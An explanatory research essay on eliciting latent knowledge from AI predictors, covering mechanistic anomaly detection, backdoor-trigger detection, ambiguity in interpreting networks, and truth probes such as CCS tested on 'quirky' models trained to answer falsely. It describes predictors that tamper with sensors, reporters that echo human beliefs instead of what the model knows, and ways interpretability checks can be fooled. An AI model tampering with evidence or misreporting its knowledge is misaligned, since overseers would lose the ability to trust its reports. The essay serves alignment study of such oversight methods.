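ARC's closest example is a test for prime numbers. The Fermat test picks a random *a* smaller than *n*, divides *aⁿ* by *n*, and passes *n* if the remainder is *a*. Prime numbers always pass, but 561 also passes for every *a*, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting one from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, all of which happen to divide 560. Numbers like this, called Carmichael numbers, are rare, and they pass because of a series of coincidences, whereas primes pass for a different reason.

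Suppose people knew only the Fermat test and invented the idea of a prime to explain why numbers pass it. If they then asked an AI for a large number that passes and also has some property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers, they might well get a Carmichael number. The vault would have the same problem if the predictor could foresee a diamond on camera but nothing in its computation efficiently distinguished real diamonds from tampering. In a sense, it wouldn't "know" which it was predicting. ARC is reluctant to exclude such a case from ELK for that reason, since the owner would still lose her diamond.

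ARC points out that the analogy is imperfect because better primality tests exist. The Rabin–Miller test, for example, checks square roots of 1. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, so the remainder for 2¹⁴⁰ must be a square root of 1. If 561 were prime, that root could only be 1 or 560, but it is 67, so 561 isn't prime. ARC knew of no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that no efficient test can tell apart. But mathematicians didn't find good tests of this kind until the 1970s, and nobody has a method that would automatically turn the Fermat test into a better one. The post's author gave about a 20% chance that a suitable general principle is true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

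ARC's main reply is that every rival approach would face the same problem. If no efficient algorithm can recognise tampering, gradient descent can't train a reporter to do it, even with perfect labels, and an analyst who understands the whole mechanism still can't tell which plans rely on tampering. I think this is roughly right, but it only shows that the objection gives no reason to prefer another method, and it doesn't make mechanistic anomaly detection any more likely to succeed.

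ARC also lists some possible solutions. Developers could add enough independent sensors that tampering becomes harder than protecting the diamond. They could make accidental tampering so unlikely that only an AI trying to tamper would manage it, then argue that such an AI must be able to recognise what it is doing. Or they could define knowledge precisely and check that the predictor has it. The last option has some appeal because a theft has many parts and leaves many traces, whereas a number being prime is more like a single fact with little structure.

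### Experiments and ARC's current bets

Researchers can test anomaly detectors without a superhuman predictor. The Alignment Research Center recommended starting with backdoors. A researcher trains a network to behave normally on clean data and differently when the input contains a hidden trigger, and a detector has to recognise the inputs that contain the trigger. Some natural cases would be more like the vault example, such as when a character in a story gets a fact wrong. The language model writing the story may lack the correct information, or it may have it and predict that the character doesn't know it.

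Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained detectors on language models' internal features to flag test cases that differed substantially from the training cases. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They think the technique may be good enough for low-stakes uses but needs better detection and evaluation for high-stakes ones. The results suggest that a simple comparison of activations may not suffice. They are weaker evidence about ARC's proposal, which depends on a formal explanation of the trusted cases that nobody can yet produce for a language model.

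The Alignment Research Center now gives the idea less attention. Its recent account describes mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan that is mostly "on the back burner". According to that account, nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, although many of the author's colleagues remain optimistic.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) puts most of its effort into estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights, using less computation than running the network on random inputs. It has an algorithm that does this for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, when results are averaged over random weights. It has also launched a public contest to improve on the algorithm's estimates. Trained networks contain far more structure than random ones, and explaining that structure is the harder part of the programme.

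Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes two bets in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks it very likely that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding these explanations is not much harder than finding the behaviour. He notes that researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a type of maths problem but can't predict that rate by analysing how the model works. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI outperforms its researchers at about 10%. ARC has done little recent work on using explanations to tell causes apart because Christiano expects that finding explanations at all will be the bottleneck.

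### The choice of trusted cases

A working test would still depend on people choosing beforehand which feature of the output to explain, which sensors to include, how large ε should be and how much each behaviour matters. In a discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a commenter explains that ARC plans to settle the last of these with a loss function for the quality of explanations, under a fixed limit on computation. If that function gives little weight to rare behaviour, the algorithm may use its computation to explain other behaviour instead.

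These choices are less dangerous than an analyst's choice between finished interpretations, because people make them before they know the test's result for a particular diamond. Choosing the trusted cases is the exception, since it requires beliefs about diamonds.

Suppose the owner has 10,000 trusted cases in which a diamond appears on camera, and sets ε at 0.1%. If five of them (0.05%) contain tampering she failed to notice, a plausibly good explanation can leave the tampering out, so the test still flags the same trick later. If twenty of them do, every explanation that covers 99.9% of the cases has to include the tampering, and the test accepts the trick as a normal reason for a diamond to appear. ARC's baseline method for training a reporter has no built-in margin for missed tampering.

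The margin helps only if the mistakes are rare, and the owner can't easily make the cases both safe and varied. If she includes only days when nobody touched the vault, she can be confident about every case, but the test may flag any new defence. Adding cases with robbers and elaborate plans reduces false alarms but raises the risk that one of the robbers fooled her.

A mistake that affects every trusted case is worse. If a realistic painting of a diamond has hung in front of the camera since before the first trusted case, then light reflecting off the painting is the normal reason a diamond appears on camera. The test would pass the painting and flag the real diamond when somebody took the painting down. The owner can guard against this by checking the pedestal herself, but only for plans the vault has carried out, and a fake good enough to fool her in person would still get into the trusted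 cases.

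## Does a network's structure settle how it should be interpreted?

Defenders and critics of interpretability disagree first about how much an analyst can learn from a network's structure. If the weights and activations permitted only one interpretation, up to trivial renaming, the analyst's beliefs about the diamond couldn't influence the result. Researchers call this property identifiability. Without it, she has to choose among interpretations, and critics expect her beliefs to influence that choice, as they would influence a trained reporter's answers.

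### Making sentences true

Suppose training could guarantee that the reporter is an honest translator. Such a reporter has a dictionary that pairs words with parts of the predictor, and it gives an answer only if the predictor's state makes that answer true under the dictionary. It can still be wrong, because training would guarantee only that it follows its dictionary, not that the dictionary is correct.

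Suppose a predictor tracks two objects, the diamond (object 1) and a fake (object 2). In the current plan, a thief has swapped them, so the fake is on the pedestal and the diamond is in his bag. The labeller has seen the footage and thinks the diamond is on the pedestal.

| Dictionary | "The diamond" means | "Is on the pedestal" means | "The diamond is on the pedestal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | object 1 | is on the pedestal | false |
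| Names swapped | object 2 | is on the pedestal | true |
| Names and property changed | object 2 | the other object is on the pedestal | false |

The second dictionary makes the labeller's answer true, but it would fail on plans where the diamond stays put. Another dictionary could define "the diamond" as whichever object the camera shows on the pedestal. This would match her answers on both kinds of plan, so training on them would favour it over the intended dictionary.

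The third dictionary assigns the wrong reference to every word, yet it gives the intended answer on every plan. We can build others like it for any number of objects. For any reshuffling π of the objects, we let each name that referred to *a* refer to π(*a*), and let each property hold of π(*a*) exactly when it used to hold of *a*. Every sentence then keeps its truth value. Ten objects have 3,628,800 reshufflings, including the one that leaves everything in place.

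Logicians call truth under an interpretation "model-theoretic truth", and it is easy to achieve. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic is true under some interpretation. So if the predictor has enough distinct parts, a reporter could work out what the labeller would say and then construct a dictionary that makes those statements true. This reporter would satisfy our definition of an honest translator and give the same answers as a human simulator.

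Asking more questions helps only when their answers don't follow logically from earlier ones, because a dictionary that makes some sentences true also makes true everything that follows from them. Unrelated questions are better tests, since two parts of the real world rarely have exactly the same structure and an accidental match tends to fail. Real networks don't store neat lists of sentences, but the argument requires only a dictionary with enough freedom.

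A network's structure doesn't settle what logicians call the intended interpretation, and neither does logic. One suggestion is to train a reporter on interpretability experts' judgements, which makes the result depend on how those experts choose. Another is to trace each concept from the point in training where it first forms. The word "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and later speakers passed it on. A variable's history might similarly show what it stands for when its present role doesn't.

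### The same problem in philosophy

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised an objection of this kind to Bertrand Russell, who had held that we learn only the structure of the physical world from science. Newman replied that we can find relations with any structure we like in any collection with enough members, because we can define a relation by listing which members stand in it. If Russell were right, we would therefore know little more about the world than how many things it contains. In the same way, if we may define the relations ourselves, any network with enough distinct states contains something with the structure of a diamond, a thief and a camera.

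Hilary Putnam's model-theoretic argument, from the 1970s and 1980s, extends the point to reference. Even a theory that passes every test we could set has many interpretations that make it true, and the theory doesn't determine which is correct. Putnam showed how to reinterpret "cat" and "mat" so that they refer to cherries and trees, while "a cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value in every possible situation. One reply is that words refer to whatever is causally connected with our use of them, but Putnam answered that "causally connected" also needs an interpretation.

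W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language from its speakers' behaviour. He argued that rival translation manuals could all fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, yet be incompatible. Someone who says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past might mean the rabbit or its undetached parts. An analyst studying a neural network has more evidence than the linguist, since she can inspect and alter its inner workings, but Quine didn't think that further physical facts would settle the translation.

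According to Donald Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter should prefer an interpretation on which the speaker's beliefs are mostly true, as she judges them, because without a background of agreement she has little reason to think she has found beliefs at all. Applied rigidly to a predictor, this principle favours the human simulator, which agrees with her even where the predictor knows better. But Davidson allowed for disagreements that an interpreter can explain, and a disagreement about a diamond behind a fake screen is easy to explain. The interpreter can assume that the predictor agrees with her about how diamonds behave without assuming that it agrees about where this one is.

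David Lewis replied to Putnam that the world makes some interpretations better than others. Some properties are more natural than others, as being green is more natural than being green until a certain date and blue afterwards. In his view, words refer to the more natural candidates, other things being equal, whether or not anyone includes this rule in their theory. This would count against a dictionary that switches between objects depending on the camera. But to apply this idea, an analyst needs to know which properties of a network are natural, and a superhuman predictor may rely on properties that seem contrived to us.

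Putnam and John Searle made a related argument about computation, to which David Chalmers replied. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes it as an argument that naive accounts of computation are trivial. Suppose a rock passes through four different states as it warms up. If we call the first and third states A and the others B, the rock has "run" a program that alternates between A and B. A natural reply is that a real computer would also have responded correctly to different inputs. But *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes Putnam's rejoinder that we can match even this counterfactual structure if we may group the rock's states however we like.

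Chalmers therefore required the computation to have several components, not just a sequence of states. Each component must correspond to a part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. This also weakens Newman's objection, because the relations must now be causal, and we have to discover causal relations rather than just list them. Weights and activations have this kind of structure. It then matters how freely an analyst may decide what counts as a part.

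### Testing an algorithm against a network

Geiger and colleagues make the idea of matching causal structure precise with *causal abstraction*. Let *L* be the network and *H* a simpler algorithm that might describe it. One map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. Another, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The two match exactly if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

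τ(result of running *L* after *i*) = result of running *H* after ω(*i*)

We get the same answer whether we intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and then run the algorithm with it.

Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm has one variable for whether the objects in the first pair match, another for the second pair, and a final step that compares the two variables.

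Suppose the first pair is two triangles and the second is a square and a circle. Only one pair matches, so the answer is no. If we set the algorithm's first variable to "doesn't match", its answer changes to yes. To test a network, we run it on another input whose first pair doesn't match, copy the activations that supposedly represent the first variable into its run on the original input, and see whether its answer changes to yes. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

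*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact match doesn't show where the network stores each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues build a small network that meets this condition. Two neurons compute *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁ and replace negative results with zero, so their outputs are equal exactly when the first pair matches. Earlier work found no such grouping in a trained network, but found the algorithm after rotating a layer's activations, which means describing them along new axes that mix several neurons.

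More elaborate translations are harder to accept. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that has one variable for whether the first pair matches but computes the final answer in a single step from all four objects. It has no separate variable for the second pair, but we can define one, since the second pair matches exactly when the first variable equals the final answer. This definition is right on every input, and suitable interventions on it have the predicted effects. But to set the first variable without changing the second, we also have to rewire the step that computes the answer, so much of the structure we claim to find comes from the translation.

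### Counting the explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested identifiability on networks small enough to list every candidate explanation, which they searched for in two ways. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

The researchers first looked for circuits that could compute XOR with the rest of the network removed, then for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. In a second search, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables with 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm. They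 did not count swapping the names of "on" and "off" as a new explanation.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. These counts omit some explanations because the search covered only the sparser circuits.

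Encouragingly, when Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A network that uses its neurons for many purposes may allow fewer alternative interpretations, and a video predictor would use its neurons this way. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so neither scale nor realistic data obviously removes the problem.

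We should be careful about applying these numbers to the vault. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons, and a circuit that can compute XOR by itself needn't be the one the full network relies on. More importantly, every variable in these explanations is a function of two inputs that anyone can see, so rival explanations differ on how the network computes XOR but never on whether an input is on. The counts show that current tests don't select a single explanation, but they don't measure how often the remaining explanations would conflict over a fact that the analyst can't check.

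### Maps powerful enough to find anything

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation may be as complicated as we like, *any* algorithm for a task matches *any* network that performs the task, under interventions that copy values from other runs. The proof also assumes that there are countably many possible inputs; that every layer preserves enough information to tell any two inputs apart; that for any desired output, some activations at each layer produce it; and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

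Roughly, the theorem holds because the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, run the algorithm itself, and choose activations that make the network give the required output. The Alignment Research Center worried about interpretations that "make up" structure in this way, and the theorem proves that they exist and can pass every test of this kind.

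Two different algorithms could predict the vault footage, one with a variable for where the diamond is and the other with a variable for where people think it is. With unrestricted maps, an analyst could find either algorithm in the same predictor and confirm it with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. Both maps would predict the result of every intervention, so interventions can't distinguish them, even though they were supposed to give her evidence that doesn't come from human answers.

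Sutter and colleagues then checked whether such maps can be learned in practice. They compared three kinds of map, based on individual neurons, linear combinations of neurons, or the output of a second, reversible neural network.

- On the task with two pairs, linear maps matched a trained network well in its early layers but much worse in the third. Non-linear maps matched it almost perfectly in all three, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the kind of map. They also reached over 80% on networks with random weights.
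- The language task was the one Mahale used, with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Only the larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned to do it. Non-linear maps nevertheless found the algorithm in models of every size, and with 100% accuracy in models that had received no training at all.

These last results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can perform the task. An untrained network has learned nothing about who gave a mango to whom, so the algorithm must have come from the map. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* raises the same doubt about scores for features and their labels.

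Some results favour the defenders of interpretability. For an algorithm that copies the first object before computing the answer, all three kinds of map stayed near 50% accuracy, roughly what guessing would achieve. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map, so a map can exist without being easy to learn. The language-task maps also failed on sentences whose names had not appeared in training, as would be expected if they had memorised how to produce the right outputs for training names such as Juana and Kristi.

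Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever *some* translation between the two exists, because the translation gives an analyst control over the network. But they deny that every such claim is a good explanation. We usually want to know what a system will do on inputs we haven't tried, and a contrived translation won't help with that. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

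This is the right standard for an analyst too, since the vault's owner cares about plans she hasn't tried. But new names differ only slightly from familiar ones, so a map that still works when Juana is replaced by a new name could fail on a theft that uses physics nobody has thought of.

### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

Restricting an analyst to simple maps does not remove the difficulty. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe an "interpretability illusion" that arises when researchers copy activations along a single direction. Their toy network has three hidden values and copies its input *x* to its output:

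*H*₁ = *x*,  *H*₂ = 0,  *H*₃ = *x*

output = 0 × *H*₁ + 2 × *H*₂ + 1 × *H*₃ = *x*

Only *H*₃ carries the signal. *H*₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and *H*₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose an analyst runs the network on 1 and tries to make it behave as if the input were 5. If she copies *H*₃ from a run on 5, the output is 5. She could instead copy the component along the direction that mixes *H*₁ and *H*₂ equally. This changes their sum from 1 to 5 and leaves their difference at 1, so *H*₁ becomes 3 and *H*₂ becomes 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second intervention also produces the right output, but it does so by changing two values that contribute nothing when the network runs normally.

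The consequences are worse if *H*₁ and *H*₃ usually agree but can differ. Suppose *H*₃ represents the diamond and *H*₁ represents what people believe about it. In the cases the analyst has studied, the mixture varies with the diamond and changes the footage as the diamond would. If she labels it "diamond" and reads it on a new plan, she learns what people would believe.

Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in a real language model on two tasks, completing sentences with the right name and recalling facts. In the name task, they found a direction that seemed to encode the positions of names, but it was in a layer that contributed almost nothing, according to an earlier analysis of the circuit. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that carried this information, and confirmed its role by tracing the mechanism as well as measuring its effect on the output.

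Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how networks spread information across neurons. They also think the toy network shows that a computation can have more than one correct description, much as *x* − *x* + *x* can be read as copying either the first *x* or the last. They consider the evidence from the language model weak, because intervening on the directions changed the model's answer as predicted in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model performed the task correctly 91.6% of the time. In their own study of another model, such interventions were about 85% accurate.

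Part of Wu and colleagues' reply depends on a miscalculation. Makelov and colleagues test for an illusion by removing the part of a direction that the output weights map to zero and checking whether the rest still works. Wu and colleagues calculate that even *H*₃ would fail this test, because copying along the remaining direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But they don't rescale that direction to a length of one, as the formula for copying requires. With this correction, the output is 5. It is also 5 for the mixture of *H*₁ and *H*₂, so in this network both the good direction and the bad one pass the test.

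A simpler check does distinguish them. If the analyst sets *H*₁ and *H*₂ to zero, the network still copies its input, but if she sets *H*₃ to zero, it always outputs zero. One successful intervention isn't enough to identify a variable, and an analyst who also checks what the network needs to work normally will avoid this particular mistake.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows a similar problem with linear maps that are less restricted than rotations. Such maps can join causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Rotations are less prone to this but fail to recover meaningful variables in tasks that need a more flexible map.

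### Who sets the limits

Limiting the map's complexity therefore rules out some interpretations but leaves more than one. In Méloux and colleagues' small networks, keeping only the simplest or sparsest explanations still left several, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Sutter and colleagues' theorem does not apply when the map must be linear, but they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in exchange for a better match, and they advise researchers to decide case by case.

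A person who chooses a limit case by case may do so after seeing what each limit implies about the diamond, which leaves the choice open to ARC's argument about selecting interpretations. The choice is less worrying if the reason for it comes from the network. The usual argument for linear maps is that they find information that later parts of the network can easily use. Sun and Toneva include a limit of this kind in their definition of a representation, which must be readable through linear maps of bounded size.

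Networks don't have to store everything linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols, using a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's size to store the symbol's position in the sequence. As of 2025, they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represented non-linearly, but Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear representation strong for some concepts. If the diamond is one of these concepts, allowing only linear maps excludes the correct one.

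The analyst also has to decide how closely a label must fit. According to Geiger and colleagues, many accounts hold that a variable represents something only if it can also *mis*represent it. Suppose a variable in the predictor responds to the diamond and sometimes to its reflection. "The diamond or its reflection" fits the variable better than "the diamond", but an analyst who always chooses the closest fit can never conclude that the predictor made a mistake. To do so, she has to prefer the simpler label and treat the responses to reflections as errors.

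That freedom can also let an analyst keep a wrong label. In the earlier circuit with the optical effect, she might label *w* "the diamond" and dismiss its response to that effect as the predictor's mistake, even though *x* tracks the diamond correctly. Before calling a response an error, she should check that no other variable in the network tracks the difference.

### Whether the surviving interpretations disagree

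The vault's owner doesn't need a unique interpretation. She needs the interpretations that pass her tests to agree about the diamond. If *m*(*s*) is the answer that map *m* gives for plan *s*, she needs

*m*(*s*) = *m*′(*s*) for every pair of surviving maps *m* and *m*′, and every plan *s* that the vault might carry out

This condition is weaker than identifiability. The reshuffled dictionaries meet it because they change what words refer to without changing any answer. Two exact copies of the diamond variable in different neurons also meet it. The diamond variable and the belief variable don't, because they have different causes and effects, so swapping them changes the network's structure. An analyst can confuse them only if her tests are too narrow or her maps are flexible enough to hide the difference.

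Even disagreement can be useful. The owner could reject any plan on which the surviving maps give different answers, without knowing which of them is right. If the correct map is among them, she will never accept a theft that the predictor recognises. The cost is that she may reject good plans as well. Suppose that there are *N* wrong maps and that each independently says "gone" on a good plan with probability *q*. The chance that they all agree the diamond is safe is

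(1 − *q*)^*N*

With *q* at 0.1%, she accepts about 90% of good plans if there are 100 wrong maps, but only 37% if there are 1,000. With unrestricted maps she would probably accept none, because for any plan some map will output "gone". Limits on complexity are therefore useful even if they leave dozens of maps. But if the limits are too strict, they exclude the correct map, and the remaining maps may then all give the same wrong answer.

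None of these experiments measured this kind of disagreement. Méloux and colleagues counted explanations of facts that were never in doubt, and Sutter and colleagues showed what unrestricted maps can do. In a more decisive experiment, researchers would simulate a vault and record both where the diamond is and where a simulated observer believes it is. They would train predictors on the footage alone, and fix the permitted maps and interventions before looking inside the predictors. They would then search for maps that pass every test on familiar plans but disagree as much as possible about unfamiliar thefts.

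If that search kept failing as the predictors grew larger and the thefts stranger, the network's structure would be enough to settle the question the owner cares about, even with many interpretations left. The critics would be right that the answer depends on the analyst's choice if the search kept finding a map that passes every test and reports the observer's belief. A proof could give a more general answer. It would show either that any two maps within a stated limit that agree on familiar interventions must also agree about the diamond on new plans, or that two such maps can disagree about it.

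## Does removing human labels keep human beliefs out of the answer?

The defenders' simplest claim is that the human simulator comes from training on human answers, so a method that doesn't use them won't return what people believe. Researchers tested such a method on language models in 2022 and 2023. It found knowledge that the models' outputs didn't reflect, but in some experiments it returned the opinion of a person mentioned in the text.

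### A probe trained without labels

The method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), the label-free probe that Burns and colleagues built. They take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write one version that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". They run both through a language model and record the activations. The probe converts each set of activations into a probability that the answer is true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Nobody tells the probe which answer is right. Training minimises the average, over many questions, of

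[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The squared difference penalises inconsistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one. The other term penalises uncertainty. Without it, a probe that always output 0.5 would have zero loss. With both terms, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth has to obey these rules and that few other features in a language model would. Whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No" is an obvious exception, so they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", which removes most of that difference. The loss is also the same for a probe that is always right and one that is always wrong, since both are consistent. Burns and colleagues counted whichever reading of the probe's output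 was more accurate, so their evaluation still used the correct answers to make that one choice.

Across ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In another test, Burns and colleagues began each prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. This reduced the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS was still 83.8% accurate on the same model. They acknowledged that the unusual text, rather than the wrong answers, may have caused the drop, because correctly answered questions had much the same effect. They also hadn't tested CCS on a model that was lying.

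### Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth isn't special in the way CCS requires. Take any property *h* that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. Let the probe output *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Its loss on every question is

[*h* − *h*]² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0

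This is the best possible score. The probe gets the same score when *h* is "a person would answer yes", so the loss ranks the direct translator and the human simulator equally, as perfect human labels do. A second theorem shows that, once we correct a slight bias in the formula, we can change any probe's answers on any set of questions without changing its loss.

The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express every property. The property that training finds depends on its inductive bias, and Farquhar and colleagues suspected that it would be the one most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the gap in the original reasoning. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

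To test this, Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, after the review and the proposed answer. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

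Next, they replaced the random word with a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive" after each review, with Alice's opinion again chosen at random. They also told the model that everyone agrees with Alice. The probes now tracked Alice's opinion instead of the review's. A probe trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the model's activations contained the review's sentiment even though CCS had not found it.

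In a third experiment, Alice never gave an opinion about the text in question. The prompt showed her identifying the topics of other texts correctly, except for texts about companies, which she always mislabeled because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. Two other unsupervised methods were less affected and mostly gave the correct topic.

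As in the failure ARC describes, the user asks about the world and learns what somebody thinks, but the cause is different. A reporter trained on human labels may simulate people because doing so matches the labels. CCS used no labels, but it found a person's opinion because that opinion was consistent and prominent.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist in better methods. A model that predicts internet text benefits from features that represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Those beliefs mostly obey the rules of logic too, so adding more rules to the loss may not exclude them. They also think there could be many truth-like features, whereas Collin Burns had suggested there would be few enough for researchers to list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Even with a short list, researchers couldn't use questions with known answers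 to distinguish the model's knowledge from a well-informed person's beliefs.

Language models are a hard test for the defenders' argument because people write down what they believe. Predicting their text rewards a model for representing their opinions, even without human labels. Predicting video does so only to the extent that people appear in the footage and act on their beliefs.

### What a probe leaves out

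These experiments don't show that reverse engineering would lead to the same mistake, because a CCS probe, like any probe, only reads information from the activations without explaining the mechanism.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what their probes detected. In the second experiment, the text contained "Alice thinks it is positive" and ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". The probe may have detected Alice's opinion, or only whether the same word appeared twice.

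An analyst could test whether the direction represents Alice's opinion or detects repeated words by changing the sentence to "Alice doubts that it is positive". The direction's value should change if it represents her opinion, but not if it detects repeated words. The analyst could also trace the direction back to see whether it depends on the word "thinks". The experiments with Alice refute the claim that removing human labels is enough to keep human beliefs out, but the defenders can still argue that causal evidence would reveal the mistake.

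### Models trained to answer falsely

CCS needed a test on models whose answers were untrustworthy. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by training eight base models on each of twelve datasets. A quirky model answers correctly if the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and makes a systematic error if "Bob" appears. In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

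Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions (the easiest quarter) and tested them on Bob's hard ones (the hardest quarter). This matches the vault owner's situation, since she has reliable labels only for easy cases. They scored probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. A probe trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe they transferred from easy questions to Bob's hard ones scored 0.79, so it recovered this share of the gap:

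(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 76%

Mallen and colleagues report 75%, using unrounded figures. Without the increase in difficulty, the best method recovered 89%.

The probe therefore usually reported the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. It did so even in a task that asked directly about belief. The prompt was "Does Bob think that this city is in the Northern hemisphere?", and Bob said yes to any city east of Greenwich, so he would put Sydney in the north. The best method recovered 92% of the gap.

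The knowledge survived even when training changed all of a model's weights. Most of the models learned Bob's errors through a small add-on to their weights, but when Mallen and colleagues retrained some models in full, the average share recovered across methods fell only from 56% to 53%. Asking the questions in many different styles had a larger effect, reducing the average in one model from 63% to 41%.

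Removing the labels didn't help. CCS recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions. Adding Bob's questions made it worse, even though the main attraction of an unsupervised method is that it can learn from questions nobody can answer. CCS did rarely learn to follow the model's output, which is useful.

The probes trained with labels had to be on the right layer. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model will give, so a probe trained on them could learn to predict either. Probes on the middle layers usually learned the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes learned the model's output. Mallen and colleagues could choose a suitable layer without using Bob's answers by taking the earliest one where the probe did nearly as well on its training questions as it did at the best layer.

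Unlike the people ARC worries about, Bob makes errors that follow simple rules the researchers taught the model, and other people know the right answers. A probe that reported what a careful expert would believe would therefore have passed every test. The quirky models show that a probe can separate what a model knows from what it outputs, but they don't show that it can also separate this knowledge from what the best-informed person believes.

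### Do truth probes work on new kinds of question?

If a model had one variable for truth, a probe that found it on simple facts should work on everything else. More recent evidence on whether probes transfer this way is mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task generally fail on others, because the directions they find are close to perpendicular. The exceptions included tests of factual recall, where probes trained on one test worked well on another. But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on a broad set of exam questions than probes trained on those questions.

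The choice of layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements were almost perfect on statements of that kind from the fourth layer onwards. But on statements containing "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 got nearly every answer backwards. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Testing on more simple statements would not have revealed it, because all of these probes did well on those.

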